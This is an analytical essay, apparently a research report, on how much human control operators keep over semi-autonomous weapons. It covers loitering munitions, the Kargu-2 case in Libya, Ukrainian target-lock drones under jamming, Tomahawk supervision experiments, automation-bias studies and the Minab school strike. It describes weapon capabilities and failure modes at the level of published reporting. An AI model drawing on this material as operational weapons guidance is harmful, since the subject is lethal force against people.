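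Their count of abort functions does not show how many of the 24 weapons an operator could stop in a dive. They describe the function as letting an operator call off a strike if conditions change between the detection of a target and the authorisation of the attack. Taken literally, this description covers only aborts before the dive begins. They probably did not mean to exclude later aborts, because elsewhere they describe the Harop's abort as a separate step after authorisation.

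The catalogue describes its entries as indicative rather than definite. It was compiled by two people who had neither used the weapons nor watched any tests. Companies tend to emphasise autonomy when selling a weapon and play it down under United Nations scrutiny. The rules under which soldiers operate the weapons are mostly unknown, so a unit may have switched off or forbidden a function described in a brochure. Because the catalogue gives priority to manufacturers' material, its finding that most of the weapons have an abort function rests mainly on claims by manufacturers or other sources.

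The conclusion about reduced control therefore rests more on argument than on observed attacks. The argument is persuasive for the Harpy, because nobody sees the target before the munition dives. The Harop, however, could allow more control than artillery, because its operator can call off a dive, while an artillery crew cannot call back a shell.

The number of munitions per operator may do more to prevent an abort than any feature of the munition itself. The Polish company WB Group claims that one person can control up to ten of its Warmate munitions in a coordinated attack. Under the Murphy and Burke formula, that would take 21 people. An operator with ten dives under way might have a working abort command for each but time to watch only one or two.

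### Kargu-2 in Libya: what one paragraph can establish

The Kargu-2, the Turkish drone at the centre of the dispute over Libya, is a seven-kilogram quadcopter that the company STM makes to attack targets such as light vehicles. The dispute began with one paragraph in a March 2021 report of more than 500 pages by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya. The paragraph concerned fighting a year earlier, when forces of the Turkish-backed government pursued retreating troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar.

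In a passage that Bode and Watts reproduce, the panel wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, had hunted down convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". Many news outlets took this to be the first time a drone had attacked soldiers on its own.

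The wording supports a much weaker claim. Because it joins the two kinds of weapon with "or", a reader cannot tell which kind attacked which convoy. The panel mentioned heavy casualties in the battle but did not directly attribute any to the Kargu-2 or state which mode the drones were in.

The panel's phrase "without requiring" leaves open whether an operator could have intervened. A drone that can finish an attack without a link may still have one, with an operator watching the video and ready to abort. The Kargu-2's range is only 5 kilometres, or 10 with an extra antenna, so an operator may well have been close enough to keep in contact. But the link may also have been down, or the operator may have launched the drone and moved on.

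STM's denial does not settle the matter either. Its chief executive at the time, Hakan Güleryüz, said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed a button. But in its 2018 publicity, STM had advertised both an autonomous mode and a "fire-and-forget" attack on coordinates entered by the user. After the UN report, STM stopped calling the drone autonomous in its publicity and stressed the operator's role. Bode and Watts think STM most likely changed its wording but not the technology.

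Even if Güleryüz was right, he was describing how an operator starts an attack, not whether the operator can stop it. STM advertises an abort function for the Kargu-2, but the source Watts and Bode cite for it is a press release from July 2021, 16 months after the fighting. It does not establish that the drones in Libya had the function.

Wreckage alone would probably not resolve this, because drones in manual and autonomous mode can be physically identical. An investigator would need the settings loaded before launch, the control station's record of when the link was up, and the operator's account of what was on the screen and which commands the drone would still accept.

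## Ukrainian drones with target lock: when the link fails in the final approach

Many Ukrainian drones with target lock finish their dive after losing their link, and their manufacturers advertise this. It is unclear whether a Switchblade does the same.

Most of these weapons are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot flies using video goggles. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics had supplied more than 50,000 target-lock modules to frontline units by the end of 2025, according to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025). Drones under full human control were still far more common.

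### Why the link fails close to the target

Armies protect their most valuable positions and equipment with jammers, which drown out the radio signals between pilot and drone. The New York Times reports that jammers became standard around command bunkers and artillery positions, and on equipment such as tanks. The interference is therefore often worst near the drone's target. 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку*, a Ukrainian report from July 2026, says Russian jamming increasingly breaks the link in the last seconds of flight.

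A drone can also lose contact with no jammer nearby. Hills and the curve of the Earth block radio signals, so a drone that had a clear path to its pilot at altitude may lose it on the way down. The problem grows with distance, since a drone 20 kilometres away tends to lose that path at a greater height than one 2 kilometres away, and still has to descend just as far.

Satellite links have a different weakness. The Hornet, an American-made drone that Ukraine uses against supply trucks, can carry a Starlink terminal. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that steep dives and sharp manoeuvres sometimes break the connection because the antenna loses the satellite (cited by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, August 2026). If he is right, diving or turning sharply during an attack can cut off the operator. Russia is also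 trying to jam Starlink, and Euromaidan Press (2026) describes a system that could do so over 20 square kilometres.

Target lock helps only if the drone gets close enough to lock on. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who complained in 2024 that Russia had placed its jammers along the front line rather than beside the targets, so drones struggled to stay connected from launch.

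### How target lock works

The pilot flies the drone by hand until the target appears on the screen, puts a cursor over it and approves the attack. From then on, software on the drone finds the marked object in each new camera image and steers towards it. This does not need the radio, because the camera, computer and controls are on board. The pilot can watch and intervene only while the link works, and if it fails, the drone keeps steering towards the marked object.

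The New York Times describes an attack on warehouses near the Russian border where jammers had already stopped two ordinary drones. For the third attempt, a pilot called Lipa flew a Bumblebee, a quadcopter with target lock. His navigator compared the video with a digital map and agreed that they had the right building. Lipa locked on and flipped a switch. The Bumblebee lost its signal on the way down, then hit an outside wall and exploded while another drone filmed. Nobody could tell whether it had hurt anyone.

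The TFL-1 is a module that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells for other manufacturers' FPV drones. It takes over for the last 500 metres or so, according to a company profile in Ukraine's Arms Monitor. DroneXL (2026) reports that the operator of a newer drone, the Kolibri 10 Advance, can mark a target from up to 1,000 metres away, even a vehicle moving at 80 km/h. If jamming interrupts the link earlier in the flight, the module's cruise mode holds the drone on course until the pilot regains control. The pilot can then still call off the attack, but an interruption after the lock may last until impact.

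The Hornet is a larger drone with wings. Its manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy, belongs to former Google head Eric Schmidt and does not publish specifications. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) describes the drone based on media reports and Russian studies of wreckage. Software labels possible targets on the operator's screen, the operator picks one, and the drone can lock on from an average of 300 to 500 metres. A defence source told Janes in September 2026 that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting.

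Under the American directive, a drone that attacks only what its operator has marked is semi-autonomous. With the Hornet, this depends partly on the unit's rules. An officer of Ukraine's Azov corps explained in The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* that the whole process can run without a person, but that his corps leaves the decision to the operator. (A Russian drone that hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had selected its own target, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026).)

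### Whether an operator can cancel a lock

At least one kind of lock can be cancelled very late. As a reporter watched, NORDA's test pilot locked an unarmed drone on to a company car and lifted his hands from the controls. The drone dived almost to the windscreen before he took over and steered it away. He repeated the attack from higher up and again overrode the software at the last moment. The New York Times notes that the conditions were easy, with daylight, low speeds and a single car in clear view. The pilot also knew in advance that he would pull away, so he did not have to notice a problem or decide how to respond.

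An earlier demonstration by the manufacturer Vyriy ended similarly. A drone chased a man on a motorcycle until his colleagues disengaged the tracking, according to a 2024 New York Times article that the NZ Herald republished.

For other modules, the evidence comes from the makers. TAF Drones lists in-flight abort as a feature of its Last Mile module, Kyiv Post reports. With the TFL-1, the operator can change the aim point or correct the attack until the link is lost, according to 24 Канал. That description doesn't mention cancelling, but the operator can achieve much the same result by moving the aim point to an empty field, as a Reaper crew does by moving its laser.

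Less is known about the Hornet. Shumlianskyi relays reports that it remains controllable in a dive and has a programmable self-destruct mode, but does not say whether an operator can trigger self-destruction during an attack.

All these options need a working link. A manufacturer could instead program the drone to abort its attack when the link fails. UNIAN reports that the Blaze, an interceptor drone made by the Latvian company Origin Robotics, self-destructs if it loses contact. The same rule would defeat the purpose of target lock on a Ukrainian FPV drone.

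### Four errors, with and without the link

The operator cannot correct any of the errors below once the link has failed. While the link still works, some are much easier to catch than others.

**The operator marks the wrong object.** An operator who notices the mistake can move the mark or take back control, but it is hard to notice in time. In May 2025 a Ukrainian developer said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets 500 metres away, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Cameras may have improved since, but a pilot who marks a vehicle from 1,000 metres may still see little more than a shape. The mistake is easiest to spot when the drone is close and the picture is clearer, which is also when the link is most likely to fail.

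The software can also move the pilot's mark. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a pilot called Mex said his system had learned to recognise cars, motorcycles and other objects, and would move a rough mark onto a car by itself. This helps if the car is the target, but if he had meant to mark a camouflaged gun beside a parked car, the software might select the car instead.

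**The lock slides to another object.** The Institute for the Study of War reports that footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 drone lock on to an armoured vehicle, then turn aside at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. The operator can correct an early slide by taking over, but there is no time to correct one just before impact, even with a perfect link. Hornets have missed because the automatic lock did not account for small obstacles. Shumlianskyi also mentions Hornets that changed target in flight and attacked infantry. He suggests that soldiers may be on the priority target list, but it is not clear whether operators or software made the change.

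If a civilian enters the scene, the operator can steer the drone away only while the link holds. After the link fails, the drone keeps following the truck even if someone is walking beside it. Published accounts of the TFL-1 and the Hornet mention no function that breaks off an attack when a bystander appears. Even with a working link, a close-up of the target may make a bystander harder to notice, because it draws the operator's eye away from the road around the truck.

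A pilot with a clear picture can see a soldier raise his hands in surrender and turn the drone away. Tracking software does not stop for raised hands, and a person who stands still is easier to follow than one who runs. An engineer in a brigade that uses the TFL-1 said that recognising people reliably would take better cameras, according to Інше ТВ's *Українські FPV-дрони отримали ШІ-наведення* (2025). Software that has trouble detecting people is unlikely to distinguish a surrender from a threat.

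The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* raises the question of how automated weapons would distinguish soldiers who want to surrender. Ukraine's deputy defence minister said a human should make the final decision in such cases. With target lock, a human does make the decision, but may make it before the soldier has raised his hands.

### How many seconds pass without correction

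A drone with a TFL-1 flying at 80 km/h takes 45 seconds to reach a target locked from 1,000 metres away. If the link fails at the moment of lock, the operator cannot correct any errors during those 45 seconds.

The table uses published speeds and lock distances.

| Drone or module | Lock distance | Speed | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFL-1 on a Lupynis-10 drone | 1,000 m | 80 km/h | 45 s |
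| TFL-1 on a Lupynis-10 drone | 500 m | 80 km/h | 23 s |
| Hornet at cruising speed | 500 m | 100 km/h | 18 s |
| TAF Last Mile, stationary target | 500 m | 120 km/h | 15 s |
| Hornet in a fast dive | 500 m | 200 km/h | 9 s |
| Hornet in a fast dive | 300 m | 200 km/h | 5 s |

Most of the speeds are maximums, so a drone flying slower would take longer. The link may also fail some time after the drone locks on. If it fails 200 metres from the target, the Lupynis-10 flies on for 9 seconds and the diving Hornet for less than 4.

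A working link would not always let the operator stop an attack. The hypothetical operator in the first section needed 12 seconds to do so, but a Hornet in a fast dive hits the target within 9. If a child ran into the road just after the lock, that operator could not save her even with perfect reception. Jamming therefore changes little for a Hornet in a fast dive, because the decision to lock is often the last useful one. For a TFL-1 that locks from 1,000 metres, a failed link can take away more than half a minute in which the same operator could have stopped the attack.

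More can also change during a longer approach. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 13 metres in 9 seconds and 63 metres in 45, enough to leave a house and reach a vehicle parked down the street. Manufacturers are nonetheless extending the lock range, because a drone that locks from further away can cope with a wider jammed area. The range of NORDA's modules rose from 400 metres to 2,000 metres by the summer of 2025. At 80 km/h, a drone would take a minute and a half to cover 2,000 metres.

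### Operation Spiderweb: continuing along a planned route

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers at Russian air bases with 117 drones it had smuggled into Russia. Ukraine said the drones hit 41 aircraft. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reports at least 13 destroyed, which is compatible with Ukraine's figure because damaged aircraft also count as hit.

According to Ukraine's account, which UNIAN summarises, some of the drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route, and their warheads armed automatically when the drones detected targets. This goes further than an ordinary target lock, where the operator chooses the target, as Lipa did by marking a particular building on live video moments before the Bumblebee dived. A drone on a planned route relies on what planners expected to find at the end of it, and an operator who has lost the signal can't check whether they were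 right.

It is unclear how much the AI did. The headline of Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* describes the drones as finding and striking their targets, which suggests that they searched for them. They may instead have followed a route to a known parking place and recognised a large aircraft there, which would be easier. The account comes from the security service that ran the operation, which had reason to make it sound impressive, and the published summaries don't give the number of drones that lost contact or what those drones hit.

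Mistakes with this method are also less likely and less harmful at a bomber base than in most places. The targets are large, distinctive and parked for long periods, and few civilians are near them. If Russia had moved a bomber and left a fuel truck in its place, the drone would still have hit a military target. Planners using the same method on a city street would have far more chances to make a mistake.

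### Fibre-optic drones: keeping the operator connected

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin cable that carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone. Jamming does not affect it, and hills do not block the signal, so the pilot can watch and steer until impact and can correct any of the four errors as long as there is time to react.

According to the Institute for the Study of War, both armies expanded their use of cable-controlled drones in 2024 and early 2025, when target-lock software was still unreliable. The cable stays on the ground after the flight, and Kyiv Post notes that enemy troops can follow it to the operators. Keeping control of the drone until the end may therefore put the crew in more danger.

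Fibre-optic cable can also be hard to get. In *8-inch UB60D FPV drone with autonomous terminal guidance system codified*, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the head of The Fourth Law, described a supply crisis and said units were switching to autonomous guidance because it was cheaper and worked at longer range. His company sells that guidance, so his comparison calls for some caution, though a shortage would be an obvious reason to switch.

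Target lock also frees the pilot sooner. Somebody has to fly a fibre-optic drone all the way to the target, whereas after a target lock the pilot can turn to the next drone. The Azov officer named the ability to launch several drones at once as an advantage of AI, though the pilot may then no longer be watching the first one.

### What the hit rates measure

Several figures suggest that target lock improves accuracy, though they come from people with different interests.

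| Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|
| Two to four times as many successful missions with the TFL-1 | The Fourth Law, which sells it |
| About 80% hits with the Lupynis-10 | A profile of The Fourth Law, with no method given |
| More than 70% direct hits with the Bumblebee | A sales pamphlet |
| 10 hits in the first 10 test launches of the TFL-1 | A military unit that then ordered more |
| About half of 20 launches of the TFL-1 successful | A pilot in the Nemesis brigade, which had bought 100 modules |

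The company's claimed multiplier has changed from an earlier two to five times, reported in Defence Connect's *The Fourth Law announces successful results with FPV drone final approach autonomy*. Defence Matters notes that nobody has published independent test data, and 24 Канал says the makers do not explain how they measured the improvement. The pamphlet's figure for the Bumblebee appears in the longer text of the New York Times article.

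The two results from military users, which Інше ТВ relays from the French newspaper Le Monde, are more informative because the users had less commercial interest in a good result. One user had no failures in 10 launches, while a brigade had 10 in 20. If every launch had been equally likely to succeed, the chance of all 10 failures being the brigade's would be only about 0.6%. The targets, conditions or crews therefore probably differed, and the brigade's result may be a better guide to ordinary combat. A captain in another brigade told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. They could still bring a large improvement under jamming, when the skilled human has no control at all.

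None of these figures measures whether the drone attacked the right target. If a pilot locks on to a baker's van, believing it carries ammunition, and the drone destroys it, the attack counts as a success. There are no public figures on how often a lock shifts to another object or how often pilots cancel one.

### A more reliable choice, or one that nobody can take back

On one view, target lock only helps a drone carry out a decision a human has already made. Mex, the pilot with the car-recognising software, said his crew could not have hit an apparent Russian tank 20 kilometres away without it. Drones without target lock are not always safer for bystanders. An ordinary FPV drone that loses its link usually falls out of the sky, as DroneXL notes, and its explosive lands in a place nobody chose. The philosopher Nathan Wood argues that people can keep control of weapons through limits they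 set in advance, even if the weapon selects its own targets. If he is right, a drone that attacks one vehicle a few seconds after its operator marked it should clearly count as under human control.

The opposing view is that the lock removes the operator's last chance to call off the attack. The legal scholar Tim McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, argues that people must be able to intervene enough to meet their usual legal obligations in an operation. A pilot who sees a family reach the truck just before the video cuts out knows enough to call off the attack but can no longer do so.

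*Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a human to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. But a pilot can verify a target properly and still be wrong 40 seconds later. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told the same outlet that the human in the loop is an illusion, because operators come under pressure to defer to the machine. His objection applies mainly to the choice of target. Once the drone has locked on and the link has failed, even an operator who resists that pressure can't intervene.

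The first view is convincing for a tank in an empty field, where little is likely to change in the last few seconds. It is weaker for the Hornet campaign against supply trucks on roads such as the one from Rostov through Mariupol to Donetsk. Civilians presumably drive on those roads too, and a truck that was alone when the operator marked it may be beside a bus when the drone arrives.

Operators can reduce this risk by marking the target later. At 80 km/h, locking on from 300 metres instead of 1,000 cuts the time between lock and impact from 45 seconds to about 14. The pilot also gets a closer look before locking on, but is more likely to lose the drone to a jammer first. Near a crowded road, it may be worth taking that chance with a drone that costs about $500.

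## Tomahawk missiles and experiments on people who supervise weapons

The people who control a Tomahawk, the US Navy's long-range cruise missile, can have more than an hour to change a decision after launch, while the pilot of a drone with target lock may have only seconds. The missile flies at about 880 km/h and can reach targets some 1,600 kilometres away, so a shot at full range takes nearly two hours, and newer versions accept commands by satellite during the flight. The extra time should make errors easier to correct, provided a controller notices them. Experiments suggest that people miss problems when they have too many missiles to watch, and that they often accept a computer's answer when it is wrong. Before Tomahawks hit an Iranian school in February 2026, an analyst's note about changes to the site had not reached the planners' database, and commanders had reportedly approved strikes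 despite warnings that some target records were out of date.

### What a controller can change in flight

Planners load the route and the target before launch. In flight, the missile compares the ground below with pictures stored in its memory to navigate and to find the target, as the defence site TWZ (The War Zone) explains. Missiles of this kind may abort by themselves if the pictures do not match. None of this needs a human, and even Tomahawks with a satellite link work this way by default. If no command arrives, the missile carries on to its original target, whether the controller approves of the plan, is busy or has lost the link.

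In 2004, the Navy introduced the Block IV, or Tactical Tomahawk, a version with a two-way satellite link. According to the Navy's public fact file, a controller can switch this missile to any of 15 alternate targets stored before launch or send it to new coordinates. It can also circle over an area until a new target appears.

The controller does not have to be on the ship that fired the missile. Raytheon, the manufacturer, described a 2015 test in which a Tomahawk took a photograph, sent it by satellite and began to circle. Controllers at the US Fifth Fleet's headquarters in Bahrain then gave it a new aim point on an island off California, and it dived on that point.

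A Tomahawk controller sees much less than a Reaper crew does. The missile reports its position and condition, and its camera can send still pictures but not continuous video of the target. For most of the flight, the controller follows a symbol along a line on a map, which looks normal even if the planners drew the line to the wrong building. A still picture might reveal the mistake if the camera takes it before the attack and the controller has some reason to study it.

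A controller who decides to redirect the missile can choose a stored alternate target or enter new coordinates. The stored alternates are quick to use, but they presumably come from the same databases as the original target, so they may be out of date too. Entering new coordinates avoids that problem but brings back the risk of a mistyped digit.

Getting permission also takes time. If a controller spends five minutes on it, the missile flies 73 kilometres in the meantime. This hardly matters when the missile is an hour from its target, but if the ship fired from 150 kilometres away, those five minutes are half the flight.

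### Supervising 8, 12 or 16 missiles

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, studied this job in a series of simulations. For *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 Navy personnel use a two-screen simulator to monitor 8, 12 or 16 missiles that flew by themselves. When an urgent new target appeared, the participants had to reassign a missile to it while also handling other tasks of varying difficulty. The researchers measured how well they did this, how much of the time they were busy, and how well they knew what was going on (their situation awareness).

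Participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance with 16 missiles, and their situation awareness was also worse. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that performance is likely to drop once an operator is busy about 70% of the time. They pointed to a similar pattern among air traffic controllers, who did worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11.

A limit of 70% may seem low, since it leaves the operator free for 18 minutes of every hour. But missiles don't wait for a free moment before they need attention. Suppose that each one needs 30 seconds of a controller's time, once every ten minutes on average. If these demands come at random and vary a lot in length, queueing theory gives a simple formula for how long a missile waits before the controller can turn to it:

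average wait = handling time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

| Missiles | Share of time busy | Average wait | Distance flown while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40% | 20 s | 5 km |
| 12 | 60% | 45 s | 11 km |
| 16 | 80% | 120 s | 29 km |

The inputs are invented, and the experiment did not measure these waits. The table only illustrates why control can deteriorate so abruptly. Doubling the number of missiles makes the wait six times as long, and the whole wait uses up time left before impact. Waits in a real salvo could be worse than the average, because if planners time 16 missiles to arrive together, the most urgent decisions about all of them fall within the same few minutes.

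Waiting in a queue may not be the biggest problem. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) distinguishes it from two other delays: the time an operator needs to get reoriented and deal with a vehicle, and the time before the operator notices that the vehicle needs attention. Adding these delays to a simulation cut the estimated number of drones that one person could handle by up to 67%, mainly because of the delay in noticing. The estimate fell by 36% even for highly automated drones whose operator steps in only when something goes wrong. A Tomahawk controller's job is closer to supervising these drones than to flying one.

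Operators can also focus on the wrong task. Cummings (2004) used instant messages as a secondary task in the Tomahawk simulation, and reported in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* that some participants became absorbed in the messages and neglected the missiles.

Sixteen is not a natural limit. Better displays or simpler tasks would probably raise the number, and a busier war would lower it. More importantly, the experiment did not test the kind of error that matters here. Participants responded to new targets that the simulator showed them. Nobody asked them to find the one missile heading for a building that should never have been on the target list. They would probably have done worse at that even with eight missiles, because nothing on the screen would have prompted them to look.

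### Whether people overrule a wrong machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A person may act on a bad recommendation, or may overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. A controller can make either mistake even with only one missile to supervise and plenty of time.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports one of the largest tests, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft in a national security scenario. They could get advice from a human analyst or from an AI, which the researchers described to some of them as highly competent, and could then change their answer.

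People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Trust also depended on the difficulty of the task and the participants' confidence in themselves. Horowitz and Kahn measured people's knowledge and did not assign it, so the results don't prove that a short course on AI makes people rely on it too much, but they are a good reason for an army to test its courses before assuming that they help.

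In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024), participants made simulated drone-strike decisions. They saw a rapid series of images with symbols marking enemies and civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say from memory whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

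When the robot disagreed, people reversed their decision about two-thirds of the time. Their initial answers were right about 70% of the time and their final answers about 50%, no better than chance. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen, though in a second experiment people trusted the most humanlike robot slightly more than the least humanlike one.

Deferring to the adviser was partly reasonable. The images flashed past so quickly that participants had good reason to doubt their memory, and a second opinion is normally useful. Their mistake was to give so much weight to an adviser with no track record at the task. A military crew might not do this with an untested program, but it would usually be working with software that had been right many times before, which gives it a much better reason to stop checking.

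Experiments on students and online volunteers can show that a tendency exists and what makes it stronger, but not how often a trained crew would make the same mistake. Crews have rules, colleagues and a commander, and they know that real people will die. They also face fatigue, deadlines and superiors who want the target hit. We don't know which of these influences matter more, so results from other trained professionals are a useful check.

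In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in a flight simulator. Every pilot who received a false warning of an engine fire shut the engine down, although other instruments showed no fire. Pilots also tended to remember signs of fire that had never been there. Those who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers' attempts to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect.

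Experience seems to help without solving the problem. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced readers were right 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers were right 82% and 46% of the time, respectively.

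In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomly gave 44 doctors trained in AI either sound advice from a language model or advice into which the researchers had inserted errors. The doctors were free to ignore the advice. Those given sound advice scored about 85% on their diagnoses, and those given flawed advice scored about 73%. This drop is much smaller than the one among the radiologists, but the tasks and scoring differ too much to attribute the difference to the training.

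All these people could check the machine against a memory, an instrument, a scan or a patient's symptoms. A missile controller who sees only a position and a set of coordinates often has no independent information to check it against.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, an attack destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026) reports 157 identified dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers died, according to *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, 2026).

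The evidence that the weapon was a Tomahawk is strong. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible for a Tomahawk strike on the school. According to Just Security, the United States is the only country in the war known to operate the missile, and experts judged photographed fragments to be consistent with one. A video shows a Tomahawk hitting the naval base next door, though not the school. Officials involved in the Pentagon's full investigation say two Tomahawks struck the building and its grounds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). AP could not verify how many munitions hit the school (*A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*).

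Much of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials. The government had not publicly accepted responsibility by September, and President Trump told reporters in the summer that he did not think the attack was American. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the investigation was nearly complete and that officials wanted to withhold the report until after the elections. The accounts that have come out agree on the central point that the American record of the site was years out of date.

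In 2013 the school building and the base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps stood in a single compound. Cohen and colleagues found from satellite images that by 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Another, from 1 December 2025, shows people standing in front of the school, according to Amnesty International's *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). But officers at U.S. Central Command worked out the target coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data, in which the building was still part of the base.

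### Why a satellite link could not help

If the missiles at Minab were of the newer type and their links worked, a controller would have seen each one on its planned route, at the right speed, heading for the planned coordinates. This is an assumption, because the officials' accounts cover the planning and not the flight. Image matching would not have helped either, because it tests whether the missile has found the building that the planners chose, and these missiles had.

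A Tomahawk fired from 500 kilometres away flies for 34 minutes. If somebody had recognised the school ten minutes after launch, a controller could have had more than 20 minutes to redirect the missile. Even a delay could have saved lives. According to the AP reconstruction, teachers began phoning parents to collect their children when news came of bombs falling on Tehran, at about 9:40 that morning. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and heard the explosions ten minutes later. With another hour, many more families might have reached the school. A missile that can circle could have provided some of that time, but nobody supervising it knew of a reason to delay it.

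It would be wrong to say that nobody on the American side knew anything. Several people or systems held part of the answer.

| Where the information was | What it showed | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | A separate, walled-off school | The target record stayed unchanged |
| An analyst's note from 2019 | Changes to the site | It sat in a system with no connection to the main intelligence database |
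| Warnings in the targeting databases | Some Iranian target records were old and needed review | Commanders approved some strikes anyway, sources told CNN |

The note is the clearest example of an error that someone found but nobody corrected. The analyst noticed the changes seven years before the strike but recorded them where the planners' database could not pick them up. A better link to the missile would not have helped, because the missing connection was between two computer systems on the ground.

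Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* summarises a CNN report from July in which two sources said that commanders had pressed ahead despite warnings for the sake of "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. A warning that a record is old is a reason to check the building, even if it doesn't reveal that the building is now a school, and recent satellite images would have shown the fence and the playground.

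### Trusting Maven to find the mistake

The investigation also raises the question of automation bias. Central Command used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff choose and process targets. Work on target lists that once took hours took minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times. Officials said some personnel relied too much on the software's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding its flaws, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

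If the officials are right, this is a form of automation bias in which people take the absence of an alarm as a sign that all is well. In the drone-strike experiment, by contrast, a robot told people they were wrong. At Minab, the target may have passed through the software without a warning, leaving people no bad recommendation to overrule.

Semafor's earlier report, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, attributes that claim to its sources, and Just Security noted that officials thought an error by an AI targeting system unlikely. This can be reconciled with the later account, because people supplied the old data and also believed that a machine would catch it. The CNN report is harder to reconcile, because staff complaints that the software gave no warning seem to contradict sources who say that warnings existed. Perhaps the warnings stayed in the older databases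 and did not appear in Maven, or perhaps commanders saw them and the staff did not. The unreleased report may settle this.

Haste probably weakened every check. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Central Command had also cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that mission reviewed the school. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory, and officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts about the site. A review would at least have given somebody the job of asking who was in the building. The people watching the car in Kabul also had no one assigned to challenge them.

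In September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the United States had aimed at the school building itself and had acted recklessly. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), on the anti-war site Antiwar.com, quotes the mission's judgment that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence". According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission also said that American forces had not properly verified the intelligence they relied on, which placed a senior Iranian commander at the site.

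If planners believed that a commander was at the site, they had a current reason to attack as well as an old file, so a forgotten record may not fully explain the strike. Checking that reason should have meant looking at the site as it was in 2026. The belief could also have made a controller reluctant to redirect the missile, as with the supposed bomb in Kabul.

Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function has already caught some anomalies. It is most useful before launch, but if it kept checking while a Tomahawk was in the air, a controller might still have half an hour to act on what it found. The alert would have to reach that controller, who would need the authority to redirect the missile without waiting for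 a commander who had already ignored a similar warning.

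## Russian one-way drones: fixed routes, added links and the Zaporizhzhia strike

The basic Shahed-136, the Iranian one-way attack drone that Russia builds as the Geran-2, has no receiver for commands, so nobody can redirect it after launch. It flies to the coordinates its crew entered. At Minab, by contrast, a controller might have been able to redirect the Tomahawks if somebody had recognised the school in time.

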